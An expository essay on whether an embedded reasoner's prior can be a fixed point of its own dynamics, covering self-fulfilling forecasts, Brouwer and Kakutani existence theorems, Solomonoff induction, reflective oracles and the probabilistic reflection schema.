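# Can an embedded reasoner's prior be defined as a fixed point of its own dynamics?

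## What does it mean for a prior to be a fixed point of its own dynamics?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before it has seen any evidence. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs, starts from a prior and changes it by a fixed rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this rule in two steps. The reasoner first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to one. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learns that the first has an alibi. The other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio between them stays at three to two.

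Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start with. After seeing a hundred black ravens, a Bayesian may become more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on the prior, and either response obeys the rule. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Some accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others want a further constraint, such as spreading probability evenly when there is no reason to favour one possibility over another.

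When a reasoner is part of the world it has beliefs about, its beliefs help cause what happens. We can therefore constrain its prior in a different way, by requiring the prior to agree with what happens when the reasoner uses it. Such a prior is a fixed point, an input that a map sends to itself.

### A reasoner inside its world

The textbook picture puts the reasoner outside the thing it predicts, which is accurate enough for some subjects. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), points out that no forecast of Halley's comet changes the comet's path. Merton contrasted this with an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads enough depositors to withdraw their money that the bank fails. He also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prophecy doesn't come true.

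In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this as a general condition, not one specific to banks. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. This makes Emmy an embedded reasoner, and her beliefs can affect what they describe. One of her difficulties is that she is smaller than the world, and a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of her.

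An embedded reasoner's other difficulty is self-reference, which unlimited memory would not cure. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road still under construction while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something different, so no map can be correct. The problem gets worse when the world contains other reasoners. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player could predict the other better than chance and played to win, each prediction would undermine the other. Game theory solves this by having both players choose each move with probability one third, so that neither prediction gives anyone a reason to play differently. Constructions that define a prior as a fixed point take the same approach, and they mostly set aside the problem of size.

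### The equation P = F(P)

Suppose the reasoner adopts, announces or acts on any candidate belief P, and the rest of the world responds, including any other reasoners that use P. Let F(P) be the probability distribution of what happens then. The map F encodes every relevant fact about how the world reacts to the belief, and P is self-consistent when P = F(P).

F takes a belief and returns what would really happen if the reasoner held it, before any evidence comes in. It is easy to confuse with Bayesian updating, which takes a belief and a piece of evidence and returns a new belief.

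A forecaster who announces the probability p that a bank will fail makes the simplest example. Depositors read the forecast and some withdraw their money, so that the true chance of failure is

F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Announcing a forecast p makes the true chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8p, so that chance is 10 per cent after a forecast of zero and 90 per cent after a forecast of certain failure. An announcement of 0.2 is too low, because it produces a true chance of 0.26, and an announcement of 0.9 is too high, because it produces 0.82. The forecast matches the true chance only when p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives 0.2p = 0.1, and hence p = 0.5.

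The word "dynamics" is fairly literal here. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.2, observes over many similar banks that 26 per cent fail, announces 0.26 next time, and then observes 30.8 per cent. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.47. Machine-learning researchers study the same process as performative prediction, where using a model changes the data on which its successor trains. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stable models as the fixed points of this repeated retraining. A prior can satisfy P = F(P) from the start, without going through these rounds, and it is meant to, because it has to be in place before there is anything to learn from.

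A self-consistent forecast can also score worse than an inconsistent one. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Announcing 0.5, the only honest forecast, gives an expected penalty of 0.25, which is the worst possible. Announcing 0 lowers the true chance of failure to 0.1 and the expected penalty to 0.1, and announcing 1 does equally well by symmetry. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards only honest reports when reports cannot affect outcomes, there are worlds with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. A forecaster who only tries to improve its score will therefore not, in general, end up at the fixed point,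 so anyone who wants self-consistency has to impose it as a condition.

In the bank example, F acts on one number, or on a short list if the forecast covers several outcomes. More ambitious constructions apply the same equation to larger objects. P may be a probability distribution over all sentences of a formal language, including sentences about P's own values, or over all infinite sequences of observations the reasoner might receive. P may also be an oracle, an outside source of answers that programs can consult while they run. In that case P is a complete table of answers to questions about how programs behave, and F returns the answers that would be correct if those programs could consult P. An oracle that meets this condition for questions about output probabilities is a reflective oracle. Where more than one answer counts as correct, F returns a set of acceptable tables, and P only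 has to belong to that set.

### Programs as hypotheses

A prior over everything that might happen needs a set of hypotheses. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using computer programs. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the procedure. The reasoner sees one bit per turn, and every program that prints bits is a hypothesis about where those bits come from. A program n bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation, the reasoner discards the programs that printed something else or printed too little, and predicts the next bit using the weights of the programs that remain.

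The result is a universal prior: a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs in some class. Write νᵢ(x) for the probability that hypothesis i gives to a sequence beginning with the string x, and wᵢ for its weight. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every hypothesis and every string. This property is called dominance, and nearly all the mixture's good properties follow from it. A predictor's loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that, on any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds hypothesis i's by at most −log wᵢ. For a hypothesis with weight 1/1024, the excess is at most ten bits, however long the sequence.

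Programs can get stuck, running forever without printing another bit, and this affects everything that follows. Suppose a program with access to random coin flips prints 1 next with probability ½, prints 0 with probability ¼, and otherwise gets stuck. Its probabilities for the next bit add up to only ¾. An assignment that can lose probability in this way, with ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), is called a semimeasure. Excluding such programs would be tidier, but no algorithm can list exactly the computable hypotheses that never get stuck, whereas listing all programs is easy.

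Sterkenburg begins with an argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave probability ½ or less. The predictor is computable, so the sequence is too, and the predictor never converges on it. A mixture that dominates every computable hypothesis would learn every computable sequence, so it cannot itself be computable. Its class of hypotheses therefore includes neither the mixture nor a reasoner that predicts with it.

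Semimeasures seem at first to provide a way out. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate Solomonoff's prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to the running total for x each time one finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches the true value. If we widen the class of hypotheses to all semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, the mixture over this wider class also belongs to it.

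A reasoner, however, predicts with the conditional probability of the next bit, ξ(x1)/ξ(x), rather than with ξ(x) itself, and a ratio of two rising estimates can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg proves that these predictions cannot be approximated from below. If they could, a program could write 1s until the rising estimate for "the next bit is 1" passed ½, then write a 0, and repeat. The estimate would always pass ½ eventually, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence. The program's output would also be computable, yet the predictor would give more than ½ to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts that guarantee. Solomonoff's predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses converge to them, but no one can tell how close the current guess is.

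Solomonoff's prior may leave out worlds in which someone acts on its predictions. This is a technicality for a reasoner outside its world, but it matters for an embedded one. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans its actions using a universal mixture over possible environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside AIXI's class of hypotheses, so the usual theorem that its predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

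It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They use a sequence of bit pairs in which the first bit represents an action and the second, representing the world's reply, copies it. Although this rule is simple, for some choices of actions the universal mixture never settles on predicting the copy. However, an adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and it remains open whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself.

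Limiting the construction to a realistic size makes the problem worse. Soares considers an inductor limited to short programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Checking all of them takes the inductor more than t steps, so any world that contains it also runs for more than t steps per turn. The inductor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

Simply adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues consider two agents. Adding the first agent's behaviour to the second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's predictions, and therefore its behaviour, which the first agent's hypotheses may now lack. Adding that new behaviour can create another gap in the same way. They conclude that the class of hypotheses must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the agents that reason with it. The underlying condition, which game theorists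 call a grain of truth, is that the prior gives positive weight to what is really happening.

### What a solution has to deliver

A reasoner can adopt a fixed point only if one exists, and some dynamics have none. The road crew example, written in terms of forecasts, has F(p) = 1 when p is below ½ and F(p) = 0 otherwise, so no p satisfies F(p) = p. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems give conditions under which a fixed point must exist.

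The equation may also have more than one solution. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors respond to the forecast along a curve instead of a straight line, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. There is guaranteed to be only one solution if the forecast's influence is always as weak as in the straight-line example, where a change in the forecast moves the true chance by only 0.8 times as much. When there are several solutions, the equation narrows the choice of prior, but picking one requires a further reason.

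*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no version of Solomonoff's prior is computable, whichever universal machine defines it, so it would be odd to require a self-referential prior to be computable. Limit-computability, a weaker requirement, is a more reasonable target. Sterkenburg raises a fair objection, though, that anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must at some point stop refining the current guess and act on it, and if a computable rule decides when to stop, the predictor is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable pattern.

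Finally, the agent that reasons from the prior should act well, which self-consistency alone does not guarantee. *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at such a point never contradict the model that produced them. On the curved bank, a forecaster who always announces a 0.9 chance of failure will see nine in ten such banks fail and find nothing to correct. Announcing 0.1 would have been just as accurate and would have saved most of the banks.

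## When must a self-consistent forecast exist?

Economists debated the equation P = F(P) long before anyone applied it to embedded reasoners. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would act on an authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. A forecaster who allows for this must publish a different number, but people react to that one too, and the corrections seem never to end.

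The reply came in two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on a market price (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones, which can change the outcome, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. In their market, suppliers decide how much to produce partly from the price they expect, so the actual price p depends on the published forecast P through some function, p = R(P). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, identifies the two assumptions that guarantee a correct forecast exists: the variables stay within bounds, and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the price. To calculate the correct forecast, the forecaster must also know R, including how far suppliers believe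 what is published.

Simon's voters might flock to the candidate a poll puts ahead (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the one behind (the underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote with no published forecast, and that for each point by which a forecast puts her above 50 per cent, she loses 0.3 points to her rival. Her share is then

F(p) = 0.55 − 0.3(p − 0.5).

Publishing the private prediction, 0.55, cuts her share to 0.535, so the prediction is wrong. Publishing 0.538 instead produces a share of about 0.538, so a self-consistent forecast exists despite Morgenstern's regress.

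### Brouwer's theorem

Both papers relied on Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite dimensions to itself has a fixed point. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its edges, and convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form such a set.

For a single probability, a self-consistent forecast must exist if F is continuous. Let g(p) = F(p) − p, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the forecast. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, so g(0) ≥ 0, and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since g is also continuous, g(p) = 0 for some p by the intermediate value theorem, and there F(p) = p. *Performative Prediction* presents the same argument as an impossible drawing exercise, which is to take a pencil from the left edge of a square to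 the right edge without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the rising diagonal.

Forecasts about three or more outcomes need Brouwer's full theorem. The gap between forecast and truth is then a list of numbers, and every number can change sign without all of them being zero at once. The theorem still guarantees a forecast with no gap, because the set of probability distributions over finitely many outcomes is compact and convex.

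### Is the continuity real?

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert thought Simon's proof was illegitimate. He argued that votes are not continuous variables and that mathematics alone cannot establish a fact about society, even a fact about what is possible. He also considered the proof redundant, since experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Aubert was wary of such models in general. In the opening of a 1984 essay, reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he attributed their popularity partly to the prestige that mathematics had earned in physics. The economist Steven Durlauf wrote in a review that the objection about continuity missed the point. The cosmologist John Barrow then repeated it in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, insisting that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices.

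Strictly, Barrow is right. Suppose there are 101 voters, and a forecast of k votes for a candidate produces 101 − k. The only fixed point is 50.5, which is not a possible result, but a forecast of 50 produces 51 and so misses by only one vote. Now suppose that changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than L votes. The forecaster's error must reach zero or change sign between two neighbouring forecasts. It can change by at most L + 1 in that step, so one of the two forecasts misses by no more than (L + 1)/2 votes. With a million voters who each respond independently, the miss would be too small to notice.

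This answers the complaint about whole numbers, and leaves Aubert's other point standing. The theorem is conditional. It says that *if* the response is continuous, a correct forecast exists, and whether people respond continuously is a matter for observation. (His charge of redundancy seems weaker to me than to its author's admirers only if past successes were luck; a forecast that once came true does not show that a correct one is always available.)

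L may also be large, because people often respond together. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the result on social-psychological grounds. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) summarises Henshel's conclusion as that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic, so the theorem rarely applies. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had shown that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

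### The regulator

A single threshold is enough to break the theorem. Suppose a regulator reads the published probability that a bank will fail and steps in whenever it is at least 0.5. Intervention lowers the chance of failure to 0.1, and without it the chance is 0.9:

F(p) = 0.9 if p < 0.5, and F(p) = 0.1 if p ≥ 0.5.

Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the bank then fails with probability 0.9, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. The gap g(p) jumps from positive to negative at 0.5 without ever equaling zero, so no forecast is right.

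Now suppose the regulator tosses a possibly biased coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5. If it steps in with probability q, the chance of failure is 0.9 − 0.8q. The response to 0.5 is therefore the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on q. This interval contains 0.5, and the forecast is correct when q = 0.5.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers responses of this kind. Let Φ assign to each point x of a set X a set Φ(x) ⊆ X of acceptable responses. If X is non-empty, compact and convex, every Φ(x) is non-empty and convex, and Φ has a closed graph, then Φ has a fixed point, meaning some x that belongs to Φ(x). A closed graph means that if forecasts converge to x and acceptable responses to them converge to y, then y is an acceptable response to x. Each example below fails exactly one of these conditions and has no fixed point.

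| Condition | Example without it |
|---|---|
| X is bounded | Prices with no ceiling, where announcing x makes the price x + 1 |
| X contains its edges | Probabilities from 0 up to but excluding 1, with F(p) = (1 + p)/2; the only solution is 1 |
| X is convex | Forecasts only from 0 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 1, with F(p) = 1 − p; the only solution is 0.5 |
| Every Φ(p) is non-empty | Response 0.9 up to 0.4, response 0.1 from 0.6, and no response defined in between |
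| Every Φ(p) is convex | At 0.5 the regulator may step in or stay out but may not randomise, so Φ(0.5) contains only 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Φ has a closed graph | The original regulator: the response is 0.9 for forecasts just below 0.5, but 0.9 is not an acceptable response at 0.5 |

The second row matters especially for priors, because some philosophers want a reasoner never to be certain of anything that evidence could overturn. A rule against probabilities of 0 and 1 removes the edges of the set, so a self-consistent forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist.

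Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by smoothing the response. Suppose the regulator misreads the forecast by an amount spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. Its chance of stepping in then rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, so the response is continuous and has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. There is such a fixed point for each size of misreading, and by compactness, some sequence of them converges as the misreading shrinks to zero. Because the original set-valued response has a closed graph and convex values, the limit is a fixed point of that response.

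The repair changes the world as well as the mathematics, since a regulator that always steps in at 0.5 still falsifies every forecast. The theorem proves only that some acceptable response makes the forecast true, and it gives the regulator no reason to use a fair coin rather than a biased one. Reflective oracles use the same device, randomising when a probability equals the threshold in the query.

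A self-consistent forecast can exist even without continuity. The Knaster–Tarski theorem allows the map from forecasts to chances to jump, but requires it to preserve order. For single probabilities, this means that a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, which holds for the bank run but not for the regulator. Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) avoids this restriction by letting the forecaster announce a set of probabilities. A set C is self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that result when the audience adopts any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set, which represents no answer. Larger sets have more subsets, so the map from sets to resulting chances preserves order however people behave, and a self-consistent set always exists.

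Suppose that the regulator steps in if any announced value is at least 0.5 and otherwise stays out, including when it gets no answer. The set {0.1, 0.9} is then self-consistent. Giving no answer or announcing only 0.1 leads to 0.9, while announcing only 0.9 or both values leads to 0.1. The forecaster has told the truth without a coin toss, but it has not produced one probability, so a reasoner that needs a single prior would still have to choose it some other way.

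### Infinitely many probabilities

A prior over every sentence of a language, or every question about a program, is an infinite table of numbers. In infinite dimensions a set can be bounded and contain its edges without being compact, and Brouwer's theorem then fails. Consider infinite lists x = (x₁, x₂, …) whose squares add up to at most 1. Write |x|² for that sum, and let

F(x) = (√(1 − |x|²), x₁, x₂, …).

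The map shifts every entry one place to the right and fills the first place so that the squares of the entries add up to 1. It is continuous under the usual distance between lists. If x were a fixed point, the squares of its entries would add up to 1, so its first entry would be √(1 − 1) = 0. Each later entry would equal the one before it, so every entry would be 0. But then the squares would add up to 0 instead of 1, so the map has no fixed point.

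In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg independently extended Kakutani's theorem to compact convex sets in locally convex Hausdorff spaces, a large family that includes many infinite-dimensional spaces. (In a Hausdorff space, distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.) In practice, this lets us choose what "close" means. If we say that a sequence of tables converges when each entry converges at its own speed, then the set of all tables of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact.

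The closed-graph condition must then hold under the same definition, which is harder to satisfy, and the shifting map fails it. The lists with a single 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere converge entry by entry to the list of zeros as k grows. F sends each of them to a list that begins with 0, but it sends the list of zeros to one that begins with 1. This happens because the first entry of F(x) depends on all the entries of x. Responses that depend continuously on finitely many entries avoid this problem. The existence proofs for reflective oracles in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) both use this infinite-dimensional theorem.

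### Existing and being found

None of these theorems proves that a reasoner would reach the fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem concerns whether a correct public forecast exists, and it holds even when successive corrections to the forecast never converge. The philosopher Roger Buck took them to mean that a correct forecast is possible when the corrections do converge, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this reading a tempting mistake.

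A self-consistent forecast can exist even if repeated revision never reaches it. When the regulator misreads forecasts slightly, the only fixed point is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.501 finds that 46 per cent of banks fail, and so announces 0.46 next time. The regulator stays out and 90 per cent fail. The forecaster then announces 0.9, the regulator steps in, and 10 per cent fail. From then on the forecasts alternate between 0.1 and 0.9.

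Someone who knows F can do better with a single probability, by repeatedly halving the interval in which g changes sign. Twenty halvings locate a fixed point to within a millionth. There may be no comparably fast method when many numbers must be chosen at once. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study a quantity ρ that bounds how much a change in the deployed model can change the next retrained one. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1. Once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin, which depends on the accuracy required, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem they think unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The problem remains this hard even when the loss is a squared error and the data respond linearly.

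*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reaches a much more positive result by weakening the requirement. The forecaster may randomise and has to pass only a chosen collection of statistical tests comparing forecasts with outcomes. Perdomo's method runs an online learning algorithm for n rounds, keeps the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one at random whenever it needs a forecast. The error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however abruptly people's responses change with the forecast.

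With the original regulator, a forecaster could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast and the average failure rate would both be 0.5, so the forecaster would do well on a test that treats nearby forecasts almost alike. But each forecast would miss the true chance of failure by 0.41. Whether this counts as predicting the bank's fate depends on whether anyone needs to rely on a particular forecast.

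Learning can also lead groups towards an equilibrium. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) describe players who all choose their moves using the same public prediction. An algorithm makes these predictions, adjusting them in response to past play, and they are often close to some Nash equilibrium. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues find that equilibrium forecasts in a model of prediction markets lie near fixed points when each trader has little weight.

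Convergence is less assured in ordinary markets. Palacio-Vera recounts a 1964 model by Rothschild in which an agricultural price settles down if the public forecast is perfect but otherwise never reaches equilibrium. All these processes also need many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, whereas a prior must be in place before the first round. To start at the fixed point, a reasoner must compute it in advance or have it built in by someone who could.

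## Can a reasoner assign probabilities to its own probabilities?

A reasoner that can do mathematics and think about itself has a belief about every sentence it can express, including sentences about its own beliefs, whereas a forecaster of bank failures needs only one number. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that truth does not allow this kind of self-reference, because no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can define its own truth.

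His proof relies on self-reference. We can number the sentences of such a language, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. For any property expressible in the language, some sentence is equivalent to "this sentence has that property". If truth were expressible, untruth would be too, and some sentence would be true exactly when it was not true.

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, describes two standard responses. One is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth for the language below it. The other is to accept that some sentences are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. But then no predicate in the language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless sentences are undefined along with the paradoxical ones. The draft became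 *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who replaced truth with probability. They wanted to understand how an AI system could trust the reasoning of its successors, but their theorem is pure logic.

### The reflection schema

Let T be a theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and let P(s) be the reasoner's probability for the sentence s. P is coherent if weights totaling 1 can be spread over the possible worlds where T holds so that P(s) is the total weight of the worlds where s is true. This is possible whenever P gives every theorem of T probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(s) = P(s and t) + P(s and not t) for all s and t.

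*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why these conditions suffice. We can go through all the sentences in order and decide whether each is true or false. When the earlier answers don't settle a sentence, we toss a coin weighted by its probability given those answers. The result is a complete description of a possible world, which includes s with probability P(s).

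Now add a symbol Pr to the language as the reasoner's own name for P. Nothing yet connects the name to the thing. A coherent P could give s probability 1 and also be certain that Pr(s) = 0. The natural way to connect them is to require, for every sentence s and all fractions a and b, that

a < P(s) < b if and only if P("a < Pr(s) < b") = 1.

No coherent P can satisfy this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, the reasoner must be certain that Pr(G) < 1 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1, and the right-to-left direction of the requirement gives P(G) < 1.

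Christiano and his coauthors kept only one direction:

if a < P(s) < b, then P("a < Pr(s) < b") = 1.

This is the probabilistic reflection schema. A reasoner whose probability for s is 0.7 must be certain that this probability lies between any fraction below 0.7 and any fraction above it, such as 0.69 and 0.71 or 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

### Why such a distribution exists

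The existence proof applies the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to a map from distributions to sets of distributions. Let A be the set of coherent distributions over the enlarged language. A is not empty, because T is consistent and so holds in some possible world, which we can give all the weight. It is convex, because an average of two coherent distributions is coherent. It is also compact under sentence-by-sentence convergence, because each condition for coherence involves only a few sentences at a time.

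For each P in A, let Φ(P) be the set of distributions Q in A that assign probability 1 to "a < Pr(s) < b" whenever a < P(s) < b. Here Pr stands for P, so these statements may be false of Q's own probabilities. A fixed point is a distribution P that belongs to Φ(P), so that Pr stands for its own probabilities.

Φ(P) is never empty. The axioms of T do not mention the symbol Pr, so we can interpret Pr as P in any possible world for T. A distribution that puts all its weight on the resulting world belongs to Φ(P). Φ(P) is also convex, because if two distributions assign probability 1 to a statement, so does any mixture of them.

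The remaining condition is that Φ has a closed graph. Suppose that the distributions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that each Qₙ belongs to Φ(Pₙ), and that the Qₙ converge to Q. If P(s) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(s) for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to a < Pr(s) < b, and therefore so does Q. The argument would fail without strict inequalities. For example, if Pₙ(s) = 0.5 + 1/n, the limit satisfies "at most 0.5" although no member of the sequence does.

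Kakutani's theorem implies that some P belongs to Φ(P), meaning that P satisfies the schema about itself. The argument does not show how to compute P and gives no reason to think P is unique.

### "My probability for this sentence is below one half"

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(H) < ½". If P(H) were below ½, the schema would make the reasoner certain that Pr(H) < ½ and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(H) > ½ and therefore certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. P(H) must therefore be ½.

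The reasoner also gives probability ½ to the sentence "Pr(H) < ½", because that sentence is equivalent to H. Still, it is certain that its probability for H lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within every narrower interval around ½. It cannot be certain that the value is exactly ½, since it would then be certain that H is false and P(H) would be 0. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses a threshold of 30 per cent instead. The reasoner then thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over.

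The regulator who stepped in at a forecast of 0.5 could make that forecast correct by tossing a coin. For H, the reasoner's uncertainty about its own exact probability takes the place of the coin. But an outsider who knows that P(H) is exactly ½ can tell that H, read as a claim about P, is false. So the reasoner's even odds are consistent with everything it believes about itself, but they are not an accurate forecast of H.

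### What the reasoner still cannot know about itself

Part of the missing converse follows from the schema. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(s) ≤ b", then P(s) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(s) lay outside that interval, the schema would make the reasoner certain that it did. The converse fails for strict inequalities. For example, P(G) must be 1, so the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1, which is wrong by less than any fraction. In the comments under Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, a coauthor compared this to ordinary programming, where nobody relies on testing rounded numbers for exact equality.

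But the error has a consequence for arithmetic. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, and by the schema it is also certain that Pr(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Probability theory normally assumes countable additivity, which implies that if every claim in a countable list is certain, their conjunction is certain too. So the reasoner must be certain that Pr(G) is below 1 but above every ordinary fraction below 1, and no ordinary number fits. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* presents the resulting theorem, due to Benja Fallenstein, that every coherent distribution satisfying the schema assigns probability zero to the worlds in which arithmetic contains only the standard numbers.

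The conflict appears only when we combine infinitely many claims. We can include every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic in T, and there is still a reflective distribution that assigns probability 1 to each of them. The same work constructs a measure on the standard worlds that satisfies the schema but is only finitely additive, so it can give probability 1 to each claim on an infinite list and probability 0 to all of them holding together. This keeps the numbers standard but gives up the limit arguments that most of probability theory relies on.

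I think the failure of general self-knowledge is more serious. The schema is a rule about P that we state from outside, and it makes the reasoner certain of each instance separately. But the reasoner gives probability 0 to the general claim that Pr obeys the schema for every sentence. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this by showing that no coherent P can obey the schema and also give positive probability to the joint claim that Pr is coherent and obeys its own version of the schema. This ended the hope of giving the claim a small positive probability at first and letting the reasoner gain trust in itself by conditioning, since conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero.

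A weaker principle avoids the obstacle by requiring only that the reasoner's expectation of its own expectation of a quantity equal its actual expectation of that quantity. The reasoner may still give weight to overestimates and underestimates of its actual expectation, as long as they cancel out. Some distributions satisfy this principle and assign probability 1 to satisfying it.

### A distribution defined by a formula

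In Christiano's construction, Pr is a new symbol that can stand for anything. An embedded reasoner is a physical system running some procedure, so we would like Pr to be a formula that describes that procedure, and P to be the procedure's output. Christiano asked whether such a distribution exists. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat answered yes in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

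The difficult step is showing that Φ(P) is not empty. The meaning of Pr is now fixed, and T may prove facts about the formula's output. If T proves that the formula gives some sentence a probability above 0.6, and P gives that sentence 0.4, then no distribution can be coherent with T and also assign probability 1 to the facts about P.

They solve this by making T unable to prove what the formula outputs. The procedure first searches for a proof in T that its output fails to match some finite specification, such as "0.4 for the first sentence and 0.9 for the second". If it finds such a proof, it outputs values that match the specification. If no such proof exists, it outputs a fixed point.

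Suppose T contained such a proof. The procedure would find the first one and match the specification in it. Tracing the search would give a proof in T that the output matches, so T would prove both that it matches and that it does not. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot rule out any finite specification. By the compactness theorem of logic, it cannot rule out any complete table of values either. Φ(P) is then never empty, and Kakutani's theorem applies as before.

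The procedure must still select one of the fixed points. Benson-Tilsen's first version keeps the fixed points that give the first sentence the lowest probability, then narrows those to the ones that give the second sentence the lowest probability, and so on. This rule defines a unique distribution, but only with the resources of set theory. The second version lists sentences that describe a fixed point and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. It then reads the probabilities off the kept sentences, rounding away any infinitesimal part. Checking consistency requires an oracle for whether a given program halts, which makes the distribution limit-computable.

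We can't do much better, because no program can separate the provable sentences of a theory of this strength from the refutable ones. If a program could compute a coherent distribution over the theory, we could use it to separate them by checking which probabilities were not 0 and which were not 1.

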